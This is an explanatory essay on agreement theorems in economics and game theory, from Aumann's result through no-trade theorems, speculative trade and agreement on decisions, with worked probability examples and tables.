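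This holds even if Bob gathers new private evidence before he replies, whereas the 1982 procedure may never converge if people keep learning new things between announcements. Hanson thought this would make his result easier to test, though still "far from easy". His result also seems closer to ordinary experience. People who argue often can usually tell each other in advance which of them will reply with the more pessimistic estimate. If those predictions are right, at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false for them.

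### Agreement without the evidence

Somebody tosses two fair coins. Ann sees one and Bob sees the other, and each states the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2 whatever they see. Their numbers are common knowledge from the start, so the procedure stops at once. Yet if either of them said how their coin landed, the other would know whether the coins match.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noticed in 1982 that agreement can fall short of pooling in this way, but they also showed that this is rare in a mathematical sense. For almost every choice of prior probabilities, announcing posteriors brings the two people to the belief they would hold if they shared all their evidence, and it does so in one step. Suppose Bob's coin lands heads with probability 0.501. Ann will then say 0.501 if she saw heads and 0.499 if she saw tails, so Bob can tell which she saw and replies with 0 or 1. A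 forum review of the paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, makes the same point with two dice whose faces have slightly different probabilities, from 16.4% to 17.0%, so that someone who gives her exact probability that the dice match also reveals her roll.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Ann's stated probability is a code for her evidence. Bob learns that evidence only if she states the probability precisely and he can decode it. If she rounds to the nearest percentage point, she says 50% in both cases and he learns nothing. Hanson notes that reaching agreement in a single step can require enormous amounts of information.

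People who give the same probability may also have more to learn from each other. In another example from the review, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses, chosen independently at random, and neither knows whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both give a probability of 90% that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin moves to about 94%, because she may have seen a different toss. She then moves to about 94% as well.

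Each person in this example treats the other's number as a clue to what the other saw. They are not compromising, since the final number is higher than either of the first two. The review's author argues that people who do not reason this way are not doing what the theorem describes, and that most would soon get stuck. They would do better to share their observations directly.

### When agreement is accurate

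Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, asked when people who agree will also be close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their evidence. Their answer depends on whether the two people's pieces of evidence are substitutes or complements. Evidence is a substitute if it is worth less to someone who already has the other person's, as when two witnesses saw the same accident from the same corner. It is a complement if it is worth more, as when two people each know half of a password.

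Frongillo and colleagues measure the worth of evidence by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate. In the matching-coins example, somebody who has seen neither coin estimates 1/2 and has an expected squared error of 1/4. Seeing Ann's coin doesn't reduce this error. For somebody who has already seen Bob's coin, seeing Ann's reduces the error from 1/4 to zero. The two coins are therefore strong complements.

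The theorem requires the two people's evidence to be substitutes at the start and to remain so after any partial disclosure by either of them. If so, exact agreement implies that both have reached the pooled estimate, however little they have said. Roughly, the reasoning is that if Ann and Bob nearly always give similar numbers, Bob can guess Ann's number approximately, so hearing it would teach him little. The rest of her evidence would only tell him exactly where her number lies within a narrow range. That helps somebody who knows only the range very little, and because the evidence consists of substitutes, it helps Bob, who also has his own evidence, no more.

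The guarantee is weak when agreement is only approximate. If the average squared gap between the two estimates is at most 4ε, then the average squared distance of each from the pooled estimate is at most 10 times the cube root of ε. To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1, Ann and Bob's numbers would typically have to be within about 0.00006 of each other, though their actual error may be much smaller than the bound. Under the same condition, people who get close to agreement also stay fairly close. When the evidence doesn't meet the condition, they can nearly agree for many rounds and then diverge sharply.

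Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, drop the condition on the evidence and ask how good people's decisions will be when they agree. In their model, Ann and Bob want the same outcome, and in each round they simultaneously name the action that looks best to each of them. A bystander who has heard only the conversation then acts. Since people can agree in one round and disagree again in the next, Bedaywi and colleagues define "lasting agreement" as the point at which both would name the same action whatever they had seen, so neither can learn more by continuing.

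People can reach lasting agreement on an answer that is probably wrong, even when their combined information would give them the right one. Suppose Ann and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 99, and the bystander must name the last two digits of the sum. The reward for a correct answer is slightly higher when that answer is 00. Whatever number Ann holds, all hundred answers are equally likely, so 00 looks best to her, and Bob reaches the same conclusion. They agree on 00 before learning anything from each other and never change their minds, although it is right only one time in a hundred and telling each other their numbers would have given them the correct answer every time.

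The loss is limited when a short conversation would have been enough. If rewards are never negative and some exchange of c bits would secure a given expected reward, lasting agreement secures at least 2^(−c/2) times that reward. In the matching-coins example, two bits would let the bystander answer correctly every time, so agreement guarantees at least half the reward. Ann and Bob's agreement secures exactly half, because a bystander who hears only that both think a match is as likely as not will be right half the time.

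Getting to lasting agreement can also take far longer than sharing the evidence. In another of the paper's games, Ann and Bob hold numbers from 1 to, say, 100. The numbers are either the same or next to each other, and the bystander must say which. Any given pair of equal numbers is more likely than any given pair of neighbours, but less than twice as likely. Someone holding a number in the middle therefore favours "different", because there are two neighbours it could be. Someone holding 1 or 100 favours "same". Each time both say "different", they rule out only the lowest and highest remaining numbers. If both hold 50, they will agree on the wrong answer for 49 rounds and switch to the right one in the fiftieth. They could have settled the question at the start if each had said whether their number was odd or even.

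## Trade, betting and what a willing partner reveals (from 1982)

People rarely take turns announcing probabilities, but they often bet and trade. A bet seems to need a difference of opinion. If Ann thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance, each expects to gain on average from an even-money bet. In 1982 several economists applied Aumann's reasoning to such deals and concluded that agreeing to a deal should often remove the reason for making it.

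*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) starts from the fact that a person's willingness to bet is evidence. When Bob offers to bet against the horse, Ann should wonder what he has heard about it, and if she accepts, Bob should wonder what she has heard.

A handshake also seems to create the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem requires. Ann makes the offer aloud, Bob accepts it, and each sees the other do it. If it is common knowledge that both are rational, it is also common knowledge that each still expects to gain, even after taking the other's willingness into account. For a simple bet, two people with a common prior cannot have this common knowledge, even if neither has stated a probability.

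### Why both sides can't expect to win

Let X be the amount Bob will pay Ann, which is negative if she pays him. Suppose they have a common prior and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the expected amount of money. Like Aumann's proof, this one averages over M, the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

If it is common knowledge that Ann expects to gain, X has a positive expected value in each of her cells in M, and therefore given M as a whole. Bob receives −X, so if it is common knowledge that he expects to gain, −X also has a positive expected value given M. These two expected values add up to zero, so they can't both be positive, and it can't be common knowledge that both Ann and Bob expect to gain. With different priors, both expected values could be positive. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, credits this risk-neutral version to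 Geanakoplos and Sebenius, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1983.

### Milgrom and Stokey's theorem

Most traders dislike risk, and most already own things whose value is uncertain. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a theorem that covers such traders. They begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season, and ask whether she should use it to speculate in grain futures or assume that prices already reflect what she has learned.

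A state in their model has two parts. One is the outcome that affects what people own or want, such as the size of the harvest. The other consists of signals, such as crop reports, which matter only as evidence about the outcome. The theorem has four conditions:

- The traders are risk-averse, or at least never prefer a gamble to receiving its average for certain.
- The starting allocation is efficient. Before the signals arrive, no exchange that depends on the harvest could make one trader better off without making another worse off. An earlier round of trading on complete, competitive markets would bring this about.
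- The traders have "concordant" beliefs, which means that they agree on how likely each signal is for each possible harvest.
- When they consider a new trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that each of them likes it at least as much as not trading.

Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between the new trade and no trade. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, they don't trade. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

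The proof turns a trade made after the traders receive their signals into a contract they could have signed beforehand. Suppose the new trade satisfies the last condition and at least one trader strictly prefers it. The traders could have agreed in advance to carry it out if the true state lay in M and to do nothing otherwise. Averaging over the cells in M, as before, shows that every trader would have liked this contract at least as much as no contract, and at least one would have liked it more.

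The contract may depend on the signals as well as the harvest. But for each harvest, the traders can replace the amounts they would exchange with the average over all signals. They agree on how likely the signals are, so they calculate the same averages and the amounts still balance. Averaging also removes some risk, which leaves none of them worse off. The resulting exchange depends only on the harvest and improves on the starting allocation, which contradicts the assumption that the starting allocation was efficient.

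The theorem requires people to agree about what the evidence means, but not to share a full common prior. Suppose Ann gives a good harvest a probability of 0.7 and Bob gives it 0.4, and they have already made whatever bets they wanted on that difference. Then they hear a report that both consider four times as likely before a good harvest as before a bad one. Ann moves to about 0.90 and Bob to about 0.73. Her odds were three and a half times his before the report, and they still are, so the report gives them no new reason to bet. It could have given them one if Bob had thought the report worthless. Milgrom and Stokey therefore allow the kind of difference in personal probabilities that Savage accepted.

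### Five signals and a one-dollar bet

Milgrom and Stokey use a small example to show that common knowledge is essential to the result. We can call its two outcomes a good harvest and a bad harvest. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the harvest is good and loses a dollar to him if it is bad. There are five possible signals, and neither Ann nor Bob can tell all of them apart. The second and third columns give the prior probability of each combination of signal and harvest.

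| Signal | Good harvest | Bad harvest | Ann's cell | Ann's probability of good | Bob's cell | Bob's probability of bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {1} | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | 1/5 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |

The signal is 3. If both use only their own information, each sees a 2/3 chance of winning and accepts. Each expects to gain 33 cents, even though the bet only moves a dollar from one to the other.

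Suppose Ann also considers what she could learn from Bob's acceptance. She knows that the signal is 3 or 4. Bob would put his chance of winning at 2/3 if it is 3 and at 5/9 if it is 4, so she expects him to accept either way. She concludes that she would learn nothing from his acceptance, and she takes the bet. Bob reasons the same way about signals 2 and 3 and also accepts.

To be fully rational, Ann and Bob must reason from the ends of the table. Bob would refuse at signal 1, where his chance of winning is only 1/5. So if Ann's cell were {1, 2}, she could infer from his acceptance that the signal was 2, which favours him by three to one, and she would refuse. For the same reason, Ann would refuse at signal 5, and Bob would refuse if his cell were {4, 5}. When the signal is 3, Ann can therefore work out that Bob would refuse at 4, so the bet can take effect only at 3, where a good and a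 bad harvest are equally likely. Bob reaches the same conclusion. The bet is worth nothing to either of them, and both will refuse if they dislike risk even slightly.

At signal 3, Ann and Bob each know that the other finds the bet attractive at first sight. But Ann can't rule out 4, and at 4 Bob couldn't rule out 5, where Ann would refuse. Their willingness is therefore mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, which is why the naive bet was possible.

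Geanakoplos and Sebenius proved that if people with a common prior and commonly known partitions first discuss whether such a bet is acceptable, the discussion reveals enough to make it unacceptable. In this example, Ann says she would accept, which rules out 5. Bob then says he would too. This rules out 1, and it also rules out 4, because with 5 gone he would know the odds were against him if the signal were 4. Ann can now tell that the signal is 3, and she no longer expects to gain.

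Milgrom and Stokey also worked out what happens to prices when markets reopen after traders receive their signals. In one equilibrium, nobody trades, but prices move to reflect all the signals together. If the only signal is the favourable crop report, the price of a claim to a dollar after a good harvest quadruples relative to the price of a claim to a dollar after a bad one. This change doesn't depend on anyone's wealth, tastes or opinion of the harvest. A trader who has seen how prices changed learns nothing more from her own signal.

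Milgrom and Stokey acknowledged that this doesn't explain why anyone would pay for information that brings no profit, or how information gets into prices if the people who have it don't trade on it. The theorem can't answer either question because it doesn't describe how prices form.

### A deal reveals less than a number

If Ann buys a share from Bob for $60, the deal shows that she values it at $60 or more and that he values it at $60 or less. Aumann's theorem assumes common knowledge of exact numbers, but these bounds are enough if the traders are risk-neutral and have a common prior. Ann's and Bob's valuations then have the same average over M. That average is at least $60 because Ann's valuations are, and at most $60 because Bob's are, so both value the share at exactly $60 throughout M and neither gains from the sale.

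Without a common prior, the difference matters. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, allows any priors and asks when the traders' information alone would prevent a trade. If one trader always knows exactly what a security is worth, nobody else should deal with her, whatever their priors. Trade can still happen if the traders could work out the value only by pooling their information. Suppose Ann and Bob each see one of two coins, as in the matching-coins example, and a security pays a dollar if the coins match and costs its owner a dollar if they don't. Whatever they see, Ann gives a match a probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 2/3. It is common knowledge that she values the security at minus 33 cents and he at plus 33 cents, so he buys it from her.

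Galanis's main theorem concerns a condition between these two. It requires that some trader would know, at one state in M, that the value was below a certain threshold and, at another, that it was above it. An expert who can always tell when an oil well is dry meets this condition. If the condition holds, no priors allow a "common knowledge trade". If it fails, and the security has a different value at every state, some priors allow such a trade. Galanis suggests that such results could help decide when to let insiders take part in a market.

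That suggestion depends on Galanis's strict definition, under which common knowledge trade occurs only if the traders' exact valuations are common knowledge and differ. The expert values a dry well at zero and any other well at more than zero, so her valuation can't be common knowledge while others are unsure whether the well is dry. But people can make a deal without knowing each other's exact valuations.

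Suppose the well is worth nothing, $2 million or $10 million. Ann knows whether it is dry. If it isn't, she gives $2 million a probability of 3/4 and so values the well at $4 million. Bob doesn't know whether it is dry. He gives the three values probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so he values the well at $6.4 million. Ann will sell for $5 million whether the well is dry or not, so Bob learns nothing from her willingness and will buy. It is common knowledge that both expect to gain, even though Galanis's condition holds.

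Announcing exact values wouldn't necessarily help. If Ann says "$4 million", Bob learns that the well isn't dry and raises his valuation to $8 million. After that, neither can learn anything more from the other's number. Galanis gives a similar example, in which the first announcement rules out the one state where the expert would have known the value. To guarantee agreement, the condition has to hold after the traders finish learning from each other.

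### Orders that may never meet

Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, points out that in many markets, the two sides of a trade never agree to it directly. Ann and another trader might each send an order to a market maker, who owns no shares and can fill a purchase order only by matching it with a sale. When Ann sends her order, she doesn't know whether a trade will take place, so the trade can't be common knowledge when she decides.

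Neeman shows that rational traders still can't gain by speculating, even though this seems to remove a condition that the no-trade theorem needs. Ann's order matters only if Bob has sent the opposite one, so she should work out what the trade would be worth in that case. She can always stay out and get nothing. If she is rational and risk-neutral, her expected gain is therefore never negative, whatever her information, and the same is true of Bob. Averaged over all states with a common prior, their gains add up to zero, so both are zero in every cell. Neeman's general theorem also covers traders who are not risk-neutral, provided they start from an efficient allocation. If both are rational and there is any chance they will trade, neither can strictly prefer trading to not trading.

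The argument no longer requires common knowledge of the trade, but it does require that Ann correctly predict when Bob will send an order and that their rationality be common knowledge. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, use the theory of how people learn to play games to weaken the requirements in another way. They show that no-trade results require neither common knowledge of the gains nor a Nash equilibrium, where each person's strategy is a best response to the others'.

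In Neeman's model, traders have the same prior, but speculation returns when they slightly doubt one another's rationality. For example, a trader might read the news each morning, reach the office at nine and place sensible orders, but if he is ever late, a junior colleague may buy what he would have sold. Trade can occur even if nobody is late, as long as some traders suspect that others may suspect that somebody is. Everyone can assign a probability close to 1 to everyone being rational, to everyone believing this, and so on. Traders who are not too risk-averse may still trade in any volume, because each thinks the other might be the one making a mistake.

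### Why people trade anyway

Many trades don't depend on differences of opinion. A farmer who sells next autumn's wheat today at a fixed price gives up a chance of profit to avoid a risk, and the buyer may have the same beliefs about the harvest. This is consistent with Milgrom and Stokey's theorem because the farmer's starting position was not efficient. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, names insurance and different priors as the exceptions to a general result that rational expectations rule out speculation.

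Needs of this kind also let other people profit from private information. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100. Nine of every ten owners want to sell because they need cash. The tenth is an insider, who will sell only if the share is worthless. A buyer can't tell them apart. In twenty typical cases, ten with a worthless share and ten with a good one, the buyer will receive ten offers of worthless shares and nine of good ones. The average share on offer is therefore worth about $47, and a buyer can pay that much without losing money on average. Those who need cash give up about $3 a share to get it, and the insider receives $47 for a worthless share. If insiders were the only sellers, every share on offer would be worthless and nobody would buy.

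Noise traders, as economists call them, are people who trade for reasons other than information. Dow and Gorton explain in a dictionary entry that theorists introduced them as a solution to the no-trade results. Black (1986) instead described them as people who trade on noise as if it were information. They are wrong to expect a profit, but he considered them essential to liquid markets. The two descriptions have different implications for the theorem, because someone who sells shares to pay a hospital bill can be perfectly rational and have the same prior as the buyer, while someone who mistakes noise for information is making an error, or at least interpreting evidence in a way that others reject.

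Two people with good reason to trade may still not do so, because each fears what the other may know. Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, describes a buyer who values an asset at slightly more than its price and a seller who values it at slightly less. Suppose each would gain $1 from the sale, but there is a 1% chance that the seller has learned the asset is worth $50 less. The buyer then risks losing $49, and will buy only if she thinks there is at least about a 50% chance that a seller without such news would go ahead. The seller has a similar worry about what the buyer may know. If the chance of bad news rises to 3%, the buyer won't buy even if she is sure that an uninformed seller would sell.

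When people are unsure how large this risk is, they also need enough confidence in each other's confidence, and so on. Morris uses this to help explain why trade in asset-backed securities broke down in autumn 2008, even for assets with no obvious losses. He also lists other causes, including bad incentives within institutions and losses among the natural buyers, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

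Trade can also arise because people interpret the same signal differently. In another of Morris's examples, two outcomes are equally likely and only Ann receives a signal about which will happen. She thinks the signal is right three times in four, while Bob thinks it is right two times in three. They agree that Ann will predict the outcome, and that Bob will pay her $24 if she is right and she will pay him $60 if she is wrong. Ann expects to gain $3 and Bob expects to gain $4. Their beliefs are not concordant, so Milgrom and Stokey's theorem doesn't apply.

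The example doesn't work if Bob trusts Ann's signal more than she does. Suppose Ann thinks her signal is right two times in three, and Bob thinks it is right three times in four. A bet that both would like must now pay her when her prediction is wrong, so let her receive $60 if it is wrong and pay $24 if it is right. If she reports her signal honestly, both expect to gain. But she would expect to make $32 by reporting the opposite, and Bob, who can see this, will refuse the bet. A difference in how people interpret evidence therefore leads to trade here only when the person with the information has more confidence in it than the other does.

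Whether new information leads to trade also depends on what people could bet on beforehand. Neeman cites a 1990 theorem by the economists Dow, Madrigal and Werlang for markets complete enough that people can make contracts about anything, including which signals they will receive. New information then gives them no common-knowledge reason to trade, even if they have different priors, because they have already made every bet they wanted. In real markets, few people can bet in advance on how others will react to a news report.

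*Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives an example in which public information leads two people to trade. Alice and Bob are equally risk-averse, and each will have five units of a good in all three possible states, so they have no risk to insure against. They then hear the same information and draw different conclusions from it. Both now prefer an exchange that leaves Alice with 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in the others, and Bob with 4.70 and 5.19. The paper shows that this can happen even among people who follow Bayes' rule for ordinary events, if the information is more general than news that an event has occurred.

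Errors in reasoning can have the same effect without any difference in priors. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, first circulated in 1989, Geanakoplos (2021) models people who take signals at face value and fail to notice when nothing happens. In one example, the states a, b and c have probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Ann can take a bet that wins a dollar at b and loses a dollar at a or c. At b, she knows that the state is b. At a she thinks it could be a or b, and at c she thinks it could be b or c. In both cases she should rule out b, because she would know if the state were b. She doesn't, so the bet always looks favourable and she always takes it, losing a seventh of a dollar on average.

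Bob, who has the same prior and no information, is happy to take the other side. It is common knowledge that both expect to gain, which the proof for simple bets seemed to exclude. The proof fails because Ann's possible beliefs don't form a partition. Three of her sets contain b, so averaging over her sets counts it too often. Geanakoplos shows that some errors are harmless. Someone who always notices when her horse is winning, and merely stays uncertain when it is losing, won't take bets that lose money on average.

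### What the volume of trade can show

Many economists have doubted that insurance and the need for cash explain all trading. Neeman quotes the financial economist Stephen Ross, who wrote in 1989 that the volume of securities trading could hardly have much to do with the "modest amount of trading required" to keep portfolios in balance. Morris agrees that volume is too large to explain without differences in belief, and concludes that models of financial markets should drop the common prior.

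The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second. If trading far exceeds what people need for other purposes, some condition of the no-trade theorem must often fail. But we can't tell from the volume which one. Neeman and Geanakoplos both assume a common prior, yet Neeman gets unlimited trade from slight doubts about rationality, and Geanakoplos gets it from mistakes in processing information. The first part also depends on an estimate of how much trade the other motives would produce, and Ross offered a judgement of plausibility, not a measurement. According to *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026), researchers have documented the behaviour of trading volume much better than they have explained it.

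Direct measures of disagreement help only a little. *GIFfluence* (2025) estimates investors' optimism or pessimism from the animated images in their online posts, and measures how much these moods differ within each half-hour. When disagreement is one standard deviation higher, trading volume in the same half-hour is about 12% higher, which is only 4.3% of a standard deviation of log volume. We would expect this correlation whether investors had different priors, had read different news or had made different mistakes. Some event could also have caused both the disagreement and the trading.

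A lack of trade is no better as evidence that people have the same prior. Theorists have proved that if people lack a common prior, there is always some bet that all of them would accept, but a market may not offer that bet. Private signals can also prevent a bet, as Ann's incentive to lie shows in Morris's second example. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris finds that two people with different priors may also refuse both sides of a bet over a range of odds, because each fears what the other knows. An experimenter in a laboratory can give people a common prior and remove their need for insurance, but nobody can do this for traders on a stock exchange.

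## Agreeing on facts without sharing goals (from 1983)

Aumann's theorem applies to Ann and Bob's probabilities even when they bet against each other on a horse and want opposite results. Many people mistakenly think the theorem is also about goals. Some conclude that rational people will come to want the same things, and others think the theorem covers only people who already do.

### No utility function

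Economists describe what someone wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the person values it. Aumann states his theorem using only priors, posteriors and common knowledge, and his proof doesn't use a utility function either. The proof therefore holds whatever goals Ann and Bob have, even if those goals change halfway through.

So the theorem can't require shared goals or show that goals converge. There is also no obvious way to extend the proof to goals, because the proof depends on the common prior, and Ann's and Bob's utilities have no shared starting point of that kind.

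A shared objective matters for whether managers can go on disagreeing about what a firm should do, but not for whether they can go on disagreeing about how likely something is. Berk and van Binsbergen (2022), two finance professors who interviewed Aumann for a podcast on business decisions, were discussing the first kind of disagreement when they told listeners that a shared objective was "probably the key assumption" behind his result.

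When the hosts asked Aumann why people disagree so much, he said that they are striving for different goals and that they latch on to data that fit their view. Different goals are enough to explain why people favour different policies. They can explain why people give different probabilities for the same event only if they also affect what people say or how they treat evidence. Someone who selects only the data that fit their view isn't conditionalizing properly.

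### An umbrella seller and an ice-cream seller

Suppose Ann sells umbrellas and Bob sells ice cream, and they must decide together whether to open a street market tomorrow. It is common knowledge that both put the chance of rain at 0.7. They also agree on what each would gain or lose by opening. If the market stays closed, both get nothing.

| | If it rains (0.7) | If it stays dry (0.3) | Expected gain from opening |
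|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $200 | −$50 | $125 |
| Bob | −$100 | $150 | −$25 |

Ann wants to open the market and Bob wants to keep it closed, but neither has made a mistake. Ann could have predicted Bob's opposition from the table, so it gives her no reason to think she has overlooked something.

Agreement about the weather can even create the conflict. Ann expects to gain from opening if the chance of rain is above 0.2, and Bob does if it is below 0.6. If Bob had started the day with an estimate of 0.4, both would have wanted to open. He would have changed his mind only after learning what Ann knew and raising his estimate to 0.7.

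Ann and Bob could still make a deal. Their gains add up to $100 whatever the weather, so if Ann paid Bob $50 to open the market, both would expect to gain. They would agree on a plan, but Bob would still prefer sunshine.

Bob's preferences are also facts about the world. If the states describe his tastes as well as the weather, "Bob wants the market closed" is an event, and the theorem applies to it. Ann can be certain that Bob wants the market closed and still want it open.

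Beliefs are harder to separate from goals when we can observe only what people choose. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, point out that a different prior can explain the same choices if the person's utilities are adjusted to match. Suppose one person gives rain a probability of 0.7 and values a dollar equally in all weather. Another gives rain 0.5, but values a dollar at 1.4 units if it rains and 0.6 if it doesn't. Since 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, they will accept the same bets. Savage's method of inferring probabilities from choices works only if a prize is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, an observer who sees two people choose differently can't tell whether they differ in their beliefs or their goals.

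"Bayesian" describes only how someone updates their beliefs, and people can update correctly in pursuit of any goal. A good poker player revises the odds after every card and every bet, then uses them to mislead the other players. Cowen and Hanson describe the theory as covering "honest truth-seeking agents", which suits their question about people who try to state their best estimates, but can wrongly suggest that Bayesian agents must be honest.

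### From probabilities to decisions

Agreement on what to decide does require shared goals. Cave (*Learning to agree*, 1983) and Bacharach (*Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model*, 1985) independently extended Aumann's result from probabilities to decisions.

Aumann later illustrated the extension with a story he credited to Bacharach. Alice and Bob, two detectives from the same police school, investigate a murder separately. They may find different clues, but they would reach the same conclusion from the same clues. The night before each must decide whom to arrest, they meet and tell each other their plans without discussing the evidence. If their plans are common knowledge when they leave, they will arrest the same person.

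The theorem represents their training as a decision procedure, a rule that assigns an action to every set of states a detective might be unable to tell apart. Besides common knowledge of the decisions, it has two conditions:

- **Like-mindedness:** both people use the same procedure, so they would make the same decision if they had the same information.
- **The sure-thing condition:** if the procedure gives the same action for each of several sets of states that don't overlap, it also gives that action for their union.

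The second condition comes from an example of Savage's, which Samet quotes in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* (2022). A businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Bonanno and Nehring's survey of agreement theorems (1997) gives a version with a detective, Alice. If she would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a stain, she doesn't need to send the stain to the laboratory.

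The proof follows Aumann's, with M again the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Alice plans the same arrest in each of her cells in M, so by the sure-thing condition the procedure gives that arrest for M. The same holds for Bob. Since they use the same procedure, and it gives only one action for M, their plans must match. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the action is to state a probability. A common prior makes people like-minded in this sense, and the averaging step in his proof establishes the sure-thing condition.

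The theorem assumes like-mindedness rather than proving it. Samet calls it "essential to assume" that two people have the same interests before inferring one's proper decision from the other's. He gives the example of two doctors who both want what is best for a patient.

The street market example shows where the proof fails without shared interests. If opening has the highest expected utility for Ann in each of her cells in M, it is also best for her given M. Likewise, if staying closed has the highest expected utility for Bob in each of his cells in M, it is also best for him given M. These conclusions contradict each other only if Ann and Bob have the same utility function.

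People with the same ambition don't necessarily share goals either. Berk and van Binsbergen note that two managers who each want to be chief executive have different objectives. The term "like-minded" can also mislead, because some writers use it more narrowly. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) uses it to mean only that people have a common prior, so their goals may be completely opposed.

### Maigret and Columbo

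In 1990 the computer scientists Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that the sure-thing condition asks for more than the bloodstain example suggests. Bonanno and Nehring set out their counterexample, which involves three suspects, here called Adams, Baker and Clark. One of them is guilty. The police follow this rule:

1. If you know who is guilty, indict that person.
2. If you have ruled out exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
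3. If you can't rule anyone out, arrest nobody.

Columbo has established only that Clark is innocent, so he plans to arrest Adams. Maigret has no clues and plans to arrest nobody. When Columbo announces his plan, Maigret still can't rule anyone out, because Columbo would also arrest Adams if he had ruled out Baker instead. Their plans are now common knowledge but still differ, even though both detectives follow the same rule.

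| State | Guilty | Ruled out by Columbo | Columbo's plan | Maigret's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Adams | Clark | Arrest Adams | No arrest |
| β | Baker | Clark | Arrest Adams | No arrest |
| γ | Adams | Baker | Arrest Adams | No arrest |
| δ | Clark | Baker | Arrest Adams | No arrest |

The rule violates the sure-thing condition. The states in the theorem include what Columbo has found out as well as who the culprit is, and Columbo's cells, {α, β} and {γ, δ}, don't overlap. The rule calls for Adams's arrest in both cells but for no arrest in their union. It seems to satisfy the condition if we consider only who the culprit is, because the sets "Adams or Baker" and "Adams or Clark" overlap. The rule calls for Adams's arrest given either set, but the condition doesn't apply to overlapping sets.

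Moses and Nachum thought the condition was at fault. It requires Columbo to consider what he would do if he knew only what Maigret knows. Maigret knows that Columbo has ruled out either Baker or Clark, but not which. Columbo can't be in that position, because he always knows whom he has ruled out. They wrote that combining two states of knowledge in this way "simply does not result in a state of knowledge at all".

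Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, traced the problem to the partition model. Suppose Alice knows a fact at one state but not at another. At the second state she knows that she doesn't know it, which she didn't know at the first. So she never knows strictly less at one state than at another, and the comparison that the sure-thing condition makes can't be made in the model.

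Samet's solution is to compare two people at the same state. If Bob knows that Alice knows everything he does, and knows what she has decided, he must make the same decision. Samet also requires that this principle can still hold when a third person, whom he calls E. P. Dummy, joins them and never knows anything the others don't.

Suppose Dummy knows exactly what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. He then knows what each has decided and that each knows at least as much as he does. He must therefore make the same decision as Alice and the same one as Bob, so the two must agree.

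Samet's principle rules out Maigret's behaviour. Maigret knows that Columbo has the same training and knows everything Maigret knows, but he ignores Columbo's decision. A police force could still sensibly adopt this policy if it wants every arrest to rest on the detective's own evidence, but the theorem wouldn't apply to that force.

Aumann and Hart's *Agreeing on Decisions* also repairs the flaw, with a formulation that avoids it, and *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* repairs it by adding beliefs at counterfactual states to the model. The objection doesn't affect Aumann's original theorem, because the probability of A given M is well defined even if nobody could ever know only that the state is in M. For the same reason, it doesn't affect people who share a prior and maximize the expected value of the same utility function.

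### When people have a reason to mislead

Goals can still affect whether posteriors become common knowledge. The procedure that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied in 1982 requires honest announcements, and people with conflicting interests may not make them.

Suppose Bob alone now decides whether to open the market, and only Ann has seen the weather forecast. The forecast is equally likely to make her probability of rain 0.5 or 0.8, so Bob's probability is 0.65. With the gains in the earlier table, Ann wants the market open in either case. Bob would open it if his probability were 0.5, because he would expect to gain $25, but not if it were 0.65 or 0.8.

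Ann would therefore like to say "0.5" whatever the forecast. Bob knows this, so he learns nothing from what she says. He stays at 0.65 and keeps the market closed. If the forecast really did put Ann at 0.5, both of them lose out, since opening the market would have gained her $75 and him $25. They also still disagree about the chance of rain, even though they have a common prior and both conditionalize correctly, because her posterior never becomes common knowledge.

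Cowen and Hanson doubt that lying explains most disagreement, because people usually have a strong impression that they believe what they say. That seems plausible, but suspecting Ann of lying has the same effect here even if she is telling the truth.

The problem disappears if Ann can show Bob the forecast. She will show it if it puts her at 0.5, so if she doesn't show it, Bob can infer that it put her at 0.8. When interests conflict, evidence that people can check may therefore convey information that a bare announcement can't.

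Self-interest doesn't always prevent agreement. According to *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011), Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille showed that strategic people in a network who care about both present and future gains still reach common knowledge of their beliefs in equilibrium. But the players in their games affect each other only through the information they reveal, whereas Ann gains directly from what Bob does.

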